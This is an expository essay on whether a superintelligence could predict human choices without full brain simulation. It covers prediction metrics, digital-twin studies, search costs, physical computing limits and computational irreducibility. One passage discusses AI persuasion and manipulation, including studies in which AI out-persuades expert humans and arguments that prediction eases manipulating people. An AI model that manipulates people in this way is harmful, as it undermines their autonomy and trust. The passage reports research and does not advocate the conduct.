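# Can a superintelligence predict people without simulating them? The cost of simulating minds and possibilities

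## What it means to predict a person without simulating them

Anyone who can predict what other people will do has an advantage over them in a negotiation, an election or a war. Writers on artificial intelligence have therefore asked how well a superintelligence could predict human beings. A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks, though still subject to the laws of physics. It might have to compute the activity of a person's whole brain, cell by cell, to predict what they will decide, or a method that takes much less computation might do nearly as well. The future can also branch in more ways than anyone could list, and the computation needed to examine every branch may limit how well any mind can predict events in general.

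### One job offer, three grades of prediction

Maria Keller, a fictional hospital pharmacist in Leeds, has a week to answer a job offer from a hospital in Bristol, and someone wants to predict her reply. *Exact prediction*, the most demanding kind, gives what one person will do, step by step. It might say that Maria will ring her sister on Tuesday, draft a refusal and delete it on Wednesday, and accept at 9.40 on Thursday, and it would include the wording of her email. *Statistical prediction* gives correct probabilities for the things she might do, perhaps 70 per cent that she accepts, 20 per cent that she declines and 10 per cent that she asks for more money. *Aggregate prediction* gives the average behaviour of a group, or the change that an intervention makes to that average, rather than anything about Maria herself. For example, 600 of a thousand pharmacists with such an offer will accept,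 and £3,000 more in salary would raise the number to 650.

No single reply can show that a forecast of 70 per cent was wrong. One test is to gather many cases in which the predictor said 70 per cent and count whether about 70 per cent of those people accepted. Someone who gave every pharmacist the group average of 60 per cent would also pass this kind of test, while knowing nothing about Maria in particular. The Brier score is stricter. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the person accepts, 0 if not), averaged over many cases, so lower is better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if Maria accepts and 0.49 if she does not, while a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way.

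Whether Maria accepts is also a much coarser question than how she will word her email. In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) observed that nobody can predict exactly what a stock trader will buy, but we can be very confident that a particular trader will not buy utilities today. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* gives a more everyday example, in which a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict the next turn, but you know where the car will end up.

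### Simulating a brain, or learning from behaviour

A *full simulation* computes a system's internal processes step by step, such as the activity of every neuron in Maria's brain. A *learned predictor* is a model fitted to past behaviour. It outputs what a person will probably do, but doesn't reproduce the processes in their brain. People often predict each other in a similar way. A friend who has seen Maria order fish at sixteen of their twenty meals together will guess fish before she opens the menu. The guess takes almost no effort and is probably right, but it relies on Maria's habits staying the same, so it fails if she became a vegetarian last week.

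Usage of "simulation" varies. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, use "emulation" for a model that matches a system's outputs by implementing the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail, which is full simulation. They use "simulation" alone for a model that matches the outputs, whether or not it implements the same causes. Their example is a large language model, an AI system that learns to predict text, trained on one person's diary. They expect it to imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly but go wrong in new situations, because a diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up, while an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The example is hypothetical. How much the missing memory matters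 depends on the question, and it may or may not affect how the person would respond to a job offer.

Dennett imagines a prediction contest between the two approaches. A Martian can compute the motion of every particle. An Earthling overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone with her husband, who is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner. She asks him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only after computing a vast number of interactions, including the braking that avoids a collision at a junction five miles away, so the Earthling's success looks like magic to the Martian.

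The Earthling treats the husband as an agent with beliefs and desires, and works out what such an agent would do. Dennett concedes that the bet is "a bit risky", and he devised the story to argue about whether beliefs are real, not about computation. But it also shows that the Earthling did most of the work earlier, over a lifetime of learning English and what people do about dinner. A learned predictor doesn't have to contain anything as easy to interpret as beliefs and desires. Live Science's *New AI system can 'predict human behavior in any situation'* reports that the makers of Centaur, a language model fine-tuned to predict human behaviour, call it a "big black box model".

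### Three costs, and an intellect that pays none of them

When people ask what simulating a mind requires, they usually have *computation* in mind. A full simulation has to work through the person's internal processes for the whole period being forecast, whereas a learned predictor needs a lot of computation for training and then a little for each answer. Whether a shortcut exists depends on the process. Some processes may be computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can find their later states faster than running them step by step.

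A predictor needs information about the person as well as computation. However much it computes, it can't work out that Maria's mother is ill if no trace of the fact reaches it. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, paid each of 1,052 American adults $60 for surveys, experiments and an interview of about two hours, which produced some 6,500 words per person. A language model then used the transcripts to answer survey questions as each person would. Much of each transcript was dispensable, since removing a random 80 per cent of it lowered the share of correct answers only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. But the survey questions were mostly about attitudes and background, and a decision like Maria's might depend on a detail in the missing part.

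*Measurement precision* is how finely a predictor must know the starting state. The restaurant friend can misremember a few meals and still guess fish. A full simulation needs the state of a brain, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, spike by spike. Precision also limits how far ahead one can predict. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* notes that for many kinds of prediction, looking further ahead takes exponentially more measurements. If errors grow tenfold every week, for example, predicting one more week ahead requires a starting measurement ten times as precise.

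In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *Essay on probabilities*, described an intellect that knows every force in nature and the position of every body at one instant, and is vast enough to analyse all of this. For such an intellect, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". He held that probability is relative partly to our ignorance and partly to our knowledge, and he thought the human mind would always remain infinitely far from this intellect.

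The idea matters to arguments about superintelligence because it is easy to assume that a mind far more intelligent than ours could foresee everything. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, cite Laplace's passage as one ground for the common assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded, on the reasoning that if the world is that predictable, enough intelligence should help in any domain. But greater intelligence most directly affects how much computation a prediction takes, and a mind subject to physics still has to obtain the facts it reasons from.

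### Keeping score

The simplest measure of a predictor is the share of answers it gets right, but that share means little without a baseline. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, the best of Park and colleagues' simulations that had no special training on those questions matched 72.8 per cent of people's answers. Random guessing matched 35 per cent, and giving everyone the sample's most common answer matched 59.3 per cent.

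When the same participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated 79.5 per cent of their answers. This *test-retest consistency* is the usual benchmark, and researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by it, which here gives 92 per cent (72.8 divided by 79.5). That ratio makes the simulation look better than it is, because always guessing the most common answer, which uses no information about the individual, scores 75 per cent by the same division. A more informative measure is how far the simulation improved on that guess relative to test-retest consistency, and it covered about two thirds of the distance between the two.

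Test-retest consistency does not strictly limit how accurate a predictor can be either. Suppose Maria gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question nine times in ten, independently each time. Her answers on two occasions then agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but a predictor that always names her usual answer is right 90 per cent of the time.

For ratings on a scale, near misses should earn partial credit. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested digital twins, which are language models that receive detailed information about one real person and answer as that person would. Their accuracy score is 1 minus the average distance between the human's answer and the twin's, measured as a fraction of the scale's range. If the human says 5 on a scale of 1 to 7 and the twin says 6, the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748,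 but random answers already averaged 0.629.

The other main measure is *correlation across people*, which shows how well the predictor tells people apart. It runs from −1 to 1, and reaches 1 when the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real answers. It compares each prediction with the average prediction and each real answer with the average real answer, so an error that is the same for everybody doesn't change it. Peng and colleagues' twins averaged only about 0.20.

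An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Five pharmacists rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to accept an offer like Maria's.

| | Own rating | Own rating two weeks later | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Chloe | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Dev | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Eva | 6 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| **Average rating** | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
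| **Share exactly right** | | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| **Accuracy by distance** | | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| **Correlation across people** | | 0.95 | none | 1.00 |

Predictor A gives everyone a 4. That is correct for three of the five people and matches the average exactly, but it doesn't distinguish Dev from Eva. Predictor B's ratings are always one point too high, so none is correct, but they put the five people in perfect order. A hospital that wants to know how much interest to expect should use A, while a recruiter who can call only one person should use B, which ranks Eva highest.

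The same pattern appears in real data. One of Peng and colleagues' outcomes was a rating of how far people felt a lack of control. Giving a twin the full personal record instead of only demographic facts raised its correlation with the human answers on this rating from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised its accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality scores, reaches the related conclusion that low average error is not by itself evidence of individualised prediction.

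*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports the correlation across people on one question separately from the correlation across questions for one person. The correlation across questions can be high even if the predictions capture nothing specific to that person. Nearly everyone agrees more with "I care about my family" than with "I enjoy being insulted", so a generic set of answers will follow the same pattern as almost anybody's questionnaire.

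Aggregate prediction has its own version, the *correlation across experimental effects*. An experiment's effect is the difference between the average responses of people who received some treatment, such as a better-paid offer instead of the original one, and people who did not. The correlation is high when the treatments that a predictor expects to work best are the ones that do, even if the predicted effects are all too large by the same factor. It was 0.92 across Park and colleagues' five experiments, although the simulated effects were typically 4.9 times too large. Five experiments is also a small number for calculating a correlation. Steve Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, describes a bigger study of 70 experiments in which the language model GPT-4 was often good at ranking treatments but overestimated their effects about twofold.

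### What turns on the answer

Long-range planning depends on how well the planner can predict people, because uncertainty about each person compounds. Suppose a plan needs ten people in turn to do something, and the planner correctly gives each a 90 per cent chance of doing it. If their decisions are independent, the plan has about a 35 per cent chance of success. At 99 per cent each, it has about a 90 per cent chance. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that better information processing helps less as plans extend further ahead, so an AI would have a much smaller advantage over humans as a chief executive than as an engineer. They cite weather forecasting, where elaborate models lose their advantage over simple ones at longer ranges, and Swedish army test scores, on which the heads of large companies rank below doctors. The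 test scores are weak evidence here, since differences among humans reveal little about a mind well outside the human range.

A reply can draw on an example from Dennett's paper. If the US secretary of state announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB, anyone could predict dozens of consequences: the president would confer with the cabinet, the secretary would lose his duties pending investigation, and newspapers would print editorials that readers would write letters about. These predictions are reliable because each is coarse enough that many different detailed events would fulfil it. A planner can also watch what happens and revise the plan. So the dispute is largely about how many steps in an ambitious plan need only coarse predictions like these, and how many depend on one person's choice of words.

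Prediction also matters for influence over people. Heninger and Johnson reason that manipulating a person is easier for someone who can predict how that person will respond to anything they see or hear, and they suspect that chaos in the brain makes some of those responses unpredictable. However, a persuader may not need to predict Maria's individual response. With good aggregate prediction, they can find the message that works best on average and send it to everyone. Tailoring messages to individuals has so far added little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites some studies in which personalisation made AI systems about 3 percentage points more persuasive, and others that found small or null effects.

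AI systems can nonetheless persuade people, and they did so better than human experts in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) puts the margin over champion debaters and professional canvassers at about 5 points across nearly 20,000 conversations. Tadepalli finds no sign of a similar effect in ordinary life, and a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), is consistent with this. Such studies measure a shift in average opinion, which a persuader can cause without being able to predict how any particular listener will respond.

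## The cost of running through every possibility, and how search avoids it

Someone negotiating with Maria in person needs to know how she will reply, unlike a persuader who sends everyone the same message. Everything she might say allows several answers, and each answer allows several more replies. One way to prepare for all of them is *exhaustive search*, which means examining every possible course of events. No computer could do this for a conversation of ordinary length, but good negotiators manage without it.

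### How possibilities multiply

Suppose there are b options at each step. Two steps then allow b × b courses of events, and d steps allow b^d. Because each further step multiplies the total by b, a much faster computer can search only a little further ahead. A computer that can examine N courses of events can search log N / log b steps ahead. With 30 options at every step, a computer 900 times as fast can search two steps further.

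In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon applied this rule to chess. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly 1,000 possibilities. A typical game lasts 40 such pairs, which gives 1,000^40, or 10^120, possible games. Shannon wrote that a machine checking one game per microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move, though his own numbers give about 10^106 years. He also considered a dictionary listing the right move for every position, but it would need about 10^43 entries, which he thought equally impractical.

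There are far fewer positions than games because many sequences of moves lead to the same position. Someone predicting people can also consider fewer possibilities when the way a situation came about doesn't affect what happens next. If Maria's decision depends only on the final salary and the starting date, a predictor can ignore the many ways the talks could have led to them.

There are many more possibilities for her exact words. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are 20,000^100 strings of 100 words, or about 10^430. Nearly all of them are gibberish, so a fairer count uses the *entropy* of English, which measures in bits how uncertain a reader is about the next character after seeing the text so far. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A text of n characters with an entropy of H bits per character is roughly like one picked at random from 2^(nH) equally likely texts.

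Shannon estimated the entropy of English by asking people to guess samples of text letter by letter. From the number of guesses they needed, he put it between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, as Teahan and Cleary (1996) recount in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*. Cover and King later used a gambling method on the same text and lowered the upper figure to 1.25. The simulations in Mahoney's *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* suggest 1.1 or less.

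A hundred words are about 550 characters, including spaces, so Shannon's range gives 2^330 to 2^715 likely replies, or 10^99 to 10^215. Grammar and sense remove at least half of the 430 zeros. Knowing the conversation so far would remove more, since an answer to a job offer is easier to guess than a page from an unknown book. But even if the context brought the entropy down to 0.3 bits per character, about 10^50 replies would remain.

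### What physics allows

Faster computers will not make such lists manageable, because physics limits how fast a computer can be. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so the Sun's entire output could power about 10^47 erasures per second. However, a computer can in principle avoid erasing anything. Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that reversible operations, such as swapping a 0 for a 1, need not release any heat. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible operations are enough for any computation.

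Reversible computers still face a speed limit. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, so it can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Lloyd applies this to one kilogram of matter, counting all the energy in its mass (E = mc²), and gets 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Splitting the work among many processors doesn't raise the total, because the energy is divided among them. Real laptops are far below the limit because almost all of their energy is in the mass of their particles and so isn't available for computing.

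An older ceiling, which Hans-Joachim Bremermann conjectured in the early 1960s, is mc²/h, or about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram. Lloyd notes that critics accused Bremermann of misinterpreting the uncertainty relation between energy and time. The dispute hardly matters here, since the two ceilings differ by a factor of four.

In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd calculates that all the matter in the observable universe can have performed no more than about 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits since the Big Bang. Waiting wouldn't help much, because *Universal Limits on Computation* gives a comparable figure for all the information an observer could process in the future if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating.

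The table shows how long one kilogram of matter computing at Lloyd's limit would take to go through each list if every entry needed only one operation. For comparison, the universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old.

| List | Entries | Time for one kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Chess positions | 10^43 | 20 billionths of a second |
| Likely 100-word replies, at 0.6 bits per character | 10^99 | 6 × 10^40 years |
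| Chess games | 10^120 | 6 × 10^61 years |
| Likely 100-word replies, at 1.3 bits per character | 10^215 | 6 × 10^156 years |
| All strings of 100 words | 10^430 | 6 × 10^371 years |

The exact limit on computation matters less than how quickly the number of possibilities grows. In a year, the one-kilogram computer could list every string of 13 words from a vocabulary of 20,000, while the entire universe, over its history, could have listed every string of 27 words.

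Quantum computers would help only in part. Grover's algorithm finds one marked entry among N in about √N steps, so searching 10⁴³⁰ possibilities would still take about 10²¹⁵ steps. No quantum algorithm can do better on a list without any structure.

### Getting the answer without the list

Most problems do have structure. In the game of Nim, players take turns removing any number of matches from one pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. Shannon gives a rule for perfect play that doesn't require looking ahead. The player writes each pile in binary, one number under another, and counts the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move is losing. Piles of 3, 4 and 5 give 011, 100 and 101, and the middle column has a single 1, so the player about to move can win. Taking two matches from the first pile leaves 001, 100 and 101, where every count is even and the opponent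 is losing.

Shannon doubted that anyone would ever find such a simple and exact rule for chess. He proposed looking a few moves ahead and then scoring the resulting positions with a rough formula: 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn, a tenth of a point for each available move, and so on. He assumed Black would choose the reply worst for White, so the program picks the move whose worst case is best. In Shannon's example, White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and the worst replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move.

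*Alpha-beta pruning*, a method that Shannon did not yet have, reaches the same answer with less work. The program scores all three replies to the first move and finds that White can be sure of +1. If the first reply it tries to the second move gives −7, it can reject that move without scoring the other two replies, because Black can hold White to −7 whatever they give. If it also tries the −6 reply first on the third move, it can reject that move too, after scoring only five of the nine positions.

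In the best case, alpha-beta pruning examines about b^(d/2) positions instead of b^d, so a program can search twice as deep with the same computation. This would reduce Shannon's 10^120 games to roughly 10^60, which the one-kilogram computer could examine in about 60 years. But the program must try the strongest moves first to achieve this, and it prunes nothing if it always tries them last. Good guesses about what will probably work therefore save computation even when the program goes on to verify everything.

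Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues used this kind of selective search to prove that perfect play by both sides in checkers (draughts) leads to a draw (*Checkers Is Solved*, 2007). Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, and their computers examined about 10^14 of them, or one in five million. Working backwards from the end of the game, they calculated the exact result of every position with ten pieces or fewer. A search forwards from the opening then only had to reach those positions. To prove that a player can secure a draw, they had to cover every reply by the opponent but needed only one adequate move for that player at each turn. The proof gives a safe strategy from the starting position, but it doesn't give the right move in every possible position.

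Chess programs could not search to the end of the game, so programmers had to decide which lines of play to leave out. Claude Shannon favoured a selective program that would follow only the promising moves. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, such programs were the most popular until the 1970s, when faster computers and better algorithms gave the advantage to programs that considered every move. Most programs today are closer to this second kind but still skip some lines.

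Better scoring also reduces the need to search. Shannon chose the numbers in his formula by hand and called some of them rough estimates. DeepMind's program AlphaZero instead learned to score positions by playing against itself. It won a 1,000-game match against the conventional program Stockfish while examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million or so. AlphaZero had done most of its work before the match, just as Dennett's Earthling had spent a lifetime learning what people do about dinner.

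*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) uses chess to argue that a superintelligence would be only modestly better than people at planning. In its experiment, the chess engine Stockfish played 100 games against itself for 20 moves, then chose the next move in each game with search budgets that doubled each time. These choices were compared with the engine's own top three moves after examining 2^34 positions, which took about four hours. Stockfish was as likely to pick one of those three moves after 2^23 positions (8 million) as after 2^30 (a billion), and beyond about half a million positions, doubling the search changed its choice only 5 per cent of the time.

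This is weak evidence about superintelligence. Because the experiment also used Stockfish to judge the moves, it couldn't detect moves that Stockfish misjudges at every depth, and AlphaZero's victory suggests that there were some. Small improvements can also decide games. By the paper's estimate, a player who finds a better move 5 per cent of the time, and never a worse one, wins 60 to 70 per cent of games.

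### Sampling, and the price of rare events

A chess program can discard a move as soon as it finds one strong reply to it, because it is built to expect the opponent's best play. Maria doesn't always pick the reply that is worst for the other side, so someone negotiating with her also needs to know how likely that reply is. The negotiator has to average over all her possible replies, weighted by their probabilities, and random sampling can estimate that average with little computation.

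Suppose a predictor has a model that gives probabilities for what each person will say next. It can generate a complete conversation by drawing each remark at random from those probabilities. By generating many conversations, it can estimate the probability that Maria accepts from the share in which she does. If the model's true probability is p and there are n independent conversations, the typical error of this estimate (its standard deviation) is √(p(1 − p)/n). The error is largest when p is 0.5, where it equals 0.5/√n, or one percentage point with 2,500 conversations. About two thirds of such estimates fall within one point of p, and raising that share to 95 per cent takes some 9,600 conversations.

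The formula doesn't include the number of possible conversations, so 2,500 samples would give the same precision whether there were a thousand or 10^430. If each conversation is 100 words long, the computer draws 250,000 words. If each one required a full simulation of Maria's brain, the computer would run 2,500 simulations, far fewer than 10^99, though even that might take an enormous amount of computation.

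Sampling can't correct errors in the model. If the model overestimates Maria's chance of choosing Bristol by ten percentage points, more samples will only give a more precise estimate of that wrong number.

A persuader can look for good options in much the same way. If the persuader draws 299 opening lines at random, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one is among the best 1 per cent, however many lines exist. Estimating Maria's response to each with 2,500 samples would take about 750,000 samples. Finding the single best line is far harder, because the persuader has to try nearly all of them if nothing about a line indicates how well it will do.

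Rare events also take many samples to estimate. An event with probability p occurs on average once in every 1/p samples, but a million samples still have about a 37 per cent chance of missing a one-in-a-million event. Estimating its probability to within about 10 per cent of its value takes about 100/p samples, or 100 million in this case. If an event never appears in n samples, a predictor can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its probability is below about 3/n.

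*Importance sampling* can reduce the number of samples a predictor needs if it knows how the event would come about. Suppose Maria will turn down the job only if three independent things all go wrong, each with a probability of 1 per cent, so that the chance of a refusal is one in a million. The predictor can sample from a distorted model in which each of them goes wrong half the time, so that one sample in eight is a refusal. It corrects for the distortion by counting each refusal as (0.01/0.5)^3, or 8 millionths, which brings the estimate back to one in a million. About 700 samples now give the precision that previously took 100 million. But the predictor has to know which three things to distort. If the refusal would come from something nobody thought of, such as an old quarrel with a doctor in Bristol, importance sampling doesn't help find it.

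### What worst-case theory adds

Pruning and sampling work on some problems, and complexity theory is the study of which problems have no efficient method of solution. The class *P* contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. *NP* contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. For example, it is easy to check that a seating plan keeps every pair of feuding wedding guests at different tables, but finding such a plan may seem to require trying a great many.

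If P equals NP, every problem with quickly checkable solutions also has an algorithm that avoids exhaustive search. Most experts believe P and NP differ, but the question was still open at the start of December 2026 (*Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture*, Quanta Magazine, December 2026). A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP.

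An approximate answer may be good enough, but it can also be hard to guarantee. Suppose the host divides the guests between two rooms and wants to separate as many feuding pairs as possible. A standard algorithm guarantees about 87.8 per cent of the best achievable number. Complexity theorists had shown that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture, proposed in 2002, is true. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture that month, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. That NP-hardness result, like similar ones for many other problems, therefore no longer depends on an unproved conjecture. Unless P equals NP, even a superintelligence couldn't quickly guarantee more than about 87.8 per cent for every guest list.

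These results concern the worst case: no fast method works for *every* guest list. The lists that hosts actually have may be much easier. Another NP-hard problem is to find the shortest route that visits each of a set of stops and returns to the start. In 2006 a team of mathematicians solved an instance with 85,900 stops and proved the answer optimal, although the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. In 1981 Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved that perfect chess play on ever larger boards takes exponentially growing time, whether or not P equals NP. Computers still beat every human at ordinary chess, because that doesn't require perfect play.

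Typical cases are not always easy, however, and people can choose hard ones on purpose. Cryptographers look for problems that are hard for almost every key. If two generals agree on a day of attack in a message encrypted with a 256-bit key, an eavesdropper has about 10^77 possible keys to try. If the cipher is good, a more intelligent eavesdropper would do better to find out the day another way, such as by bribing a clerk or watching the fuel deliveries.

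### Trying every program

The most general kind of exhaustive search goes through computer programs instead of moves or sentences. *Solomonoff induction* predicts how a sequence of data will continue by considering every program that could have produced the data so far. It averages these programs' predictions, giving a program of l bits a weight of 2^(−l), so each additional bit halves the weight. No computer can do this in full, because some programs run forever and there is no general way to tell which.

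*Levin search* is a version for problems whose solutions are easy to check. It runs all programs in parallel, giving each program of l bits a fraction 2^(−l) of the total time, and checks their outputs. If a program of l bits can solve the problem in t steps, Levin search finds the solution within about 2^l × t steps. The factor 2^l stays the same as the problem grows, so in theory the method is within a constant factor of the best possible. In practice the constant is far too large. If the best program is only 100 bits long and takes one second, Levin search could take 4 × 10^22 years.

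The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI as a definition of an ideal agent. It uses Solomonoff's weighting to choose actions as well as to predict. A computer could run a restricted version, AIXI-tl, which considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per decision. One decision then takes about t × 2^l steps. Lloyd's 10^120 operations would be enough to run every program of up to roughly 400 bits (50 characters of text) for one step.

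In *Dreams of AIXI*, a 2010 essay on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell took AIXI as evidence that simulation is the core of intelligence. He argued that as minds approach the ideal, their simulations will approach the fidelity of real universes, with conscious beings inside them. In the comments he added that future intelligences would create beings like us by thinking about our time in enough detail, and could hardly avoid this if they wanted to understand it deeply.

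One commenter objected that a universe like ours "isn't even big enough to simulate all possible stars", let alone run every program up to a useful length. Cannell replied that only the time grows exponentially, because a computer can reuse the same memory for each program. But he accepted that no superintelligence would run pure AIXI. It would use approximations that scale far better, as he thought the mammalian brain already does. He added that someone who understands a computer's architecture can run its software without simulating its molecules.

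With these concessions, the argument no longer shows that predicting people requires simulating them in full. If every approximate model counts as a simulation, intelligence may well consist largely of simulation. But the learned model that predicts Maria will order fish then counts as a simulation too, even though it doesn't contain a person.

A programmer raised a separate objection, that people rarely need to know *everything* a program will do. The owner of a chess program wants it to obey the rules and win, and a bank wants its software not to lose money. Someone who understands the code can often establish such things without running it. The programmer wrote a short program that adds up a list of numbers, had never run it, and offered $10 for an input that would make it fail. A reader, also without running the program, found one, a list that loops back on itself so that the addition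 never ends. Cannell replied that the only general way to know the complete output of a complex program, or of a mind, is to run it. That reply concerns exact prediction, but the programmer was defending something closer to predicting whether Maria will accept.

### Planning a long way ahead

Long-term planning seems to need exhaustive search more than any other task does, and some writers have argued that this limits intelligence. Kaj Sotala sets out their argument in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* The number of possibilities a planner must evaluate grows exponentially with how far ahead it looks. Noise also accumulates in its model of the world, so that beyond some horizon more computing power makes little difference. Sotala gives an example from the psychologists Kahneman and Klein. If the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had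 been female, the twentieth century would surely have gone very differently, but nobody can say how.

Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think that humans are close to them. His best evidence comes from a forecasting tournament in which the top participants, the "superforecasters", predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. If forecasting worked by enumeration, looking three times as far ahead would mean cubing the number of cases, for instance from 1,000 to a billion. Some of the superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on many questions, so they can't have enumerated the cases. The comparison is between humans, though, so it is weak evidence of how much further ahead a machine could predict. Sotala also cites evidence that the accuracy of geopolitical forecasts falls towards chance at three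 to five years.

Experts in other fields don't run through every possibility either. Sotala retells Klein's story of a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was too hot and too quiet for a kitchen fire, and the lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why. Moments later the floor collapsed into a burning basement he hadn't known was there. In another of Klein's examples, a professor forecast Poland's change to a market economy fairly well with just three variables: inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. He expected unemployment to rise faster than it did, probably because the government was slower to close unproductive factories than it had promised. Improving the model would take one more variable for the government's caution, without listing everything that might happen in Poland.

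An early version of *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* calls a single plan that accounts for every possibility "surely impossible", but argues that an AI could still adapt to events faster than its human opponents. For example, if each of 20 steps can turn out in ten ways, a complete plan made in advance needs 10^20 branches. If the planner instead looks three steps ahead, takes one step, sees what happens and repeats the process, it examines 1,000 branches each time, or 20,000 in all.

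But such a planner misses any harm that first appears on the fourth step. Shannon noticed the same weakness in chess. A program that stops searching just after it captures a queen will score the position as a queen ahead, even if the opponent is about to capture its queen in return. He recommended continuing the search until the exchanges are over and the position is quiet. It is harder to tell when a human situation is quiet, and some steps are hard to reverse. Maria can ask for another week at almost any point in the talks, but not after she has resigned from the hospital in Leeds.

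## Theorems on when a process can be predicted faster than it runs

A planner who looks only a few steps ahead has fewer possible futures to examine, but still has to work out where each one leads. Sometimes a formula gives the answer directly, as when astronomers calculate where a planet will be in ten years without first calculating where it will be tomorrow. For other processes, the only known method is to run them from beginning to end. If human thought is like that, even a superintelligence would have to compute everything that leads up to Maria's action to find out exactly what she will do.

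### Rule 110 and Wolfram's claim

The physicist Stephen Wolfram studied this possibility with some of the simplest programs there are. An *elementary cellular automaton* is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. All the cells change at once, and the new value of each depends only on its own old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, so a rule is a list of eight answers, and there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbered them by reading the eight answers as a binary number. Rule 110 is 01101110:

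| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In other words, a 0 takes the value of its right-hand neighbour, and a 1 stays 1 unless both its neighbours are 1 as well. If the row starts with a single 1 and 0s everywhere else, the first five steps are:

| Step | Cells |
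|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 |
| 3 | 0 0 1 1 0 1 |
| 4 | 0 1 1 1 1 1 |
| 5 | 1 1 0 0 0 1 |

At step 2, for example, the middle of the three 1s has a 1 on each side, so it becomes 0 at step 3. Over thousands of steps, small patterns travel across a regular background and collide, and nobody knows a formula for the result.

In his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram claimed that many such systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that predicting one takes "as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself". *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) calls this claim ambiguous because Wolfram neither specifies what counts as a step nor gives a formal proof. Wolfram also applied the idea to human brains, writing, "I strongly suspect that their overall behavior corresponds to an irreducible computation" (quoted in Krumm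 and Müller, 2021, *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*).

### Processes with a shortcut

Tabatabaei Ghomi's example of a reducible process is a colony that starts with one bacterium. Every bacterium divides once per generation, and none dies. A program can find the population after n generations by adding one for each division, which takes 2^n − 1 additions. It can also double the total once per generation, which takes n steps, or calculate 2^n by repeated squaring, which takes about log n steps. For 64 generations, counting every division takes about 18 billion billion additions, doubling takes 64 steps, and squaring takes six (2, 4, 16, 256 and so on). The doubling program doesn't track individual bacteria, and the squaring program also skips most of the generations.

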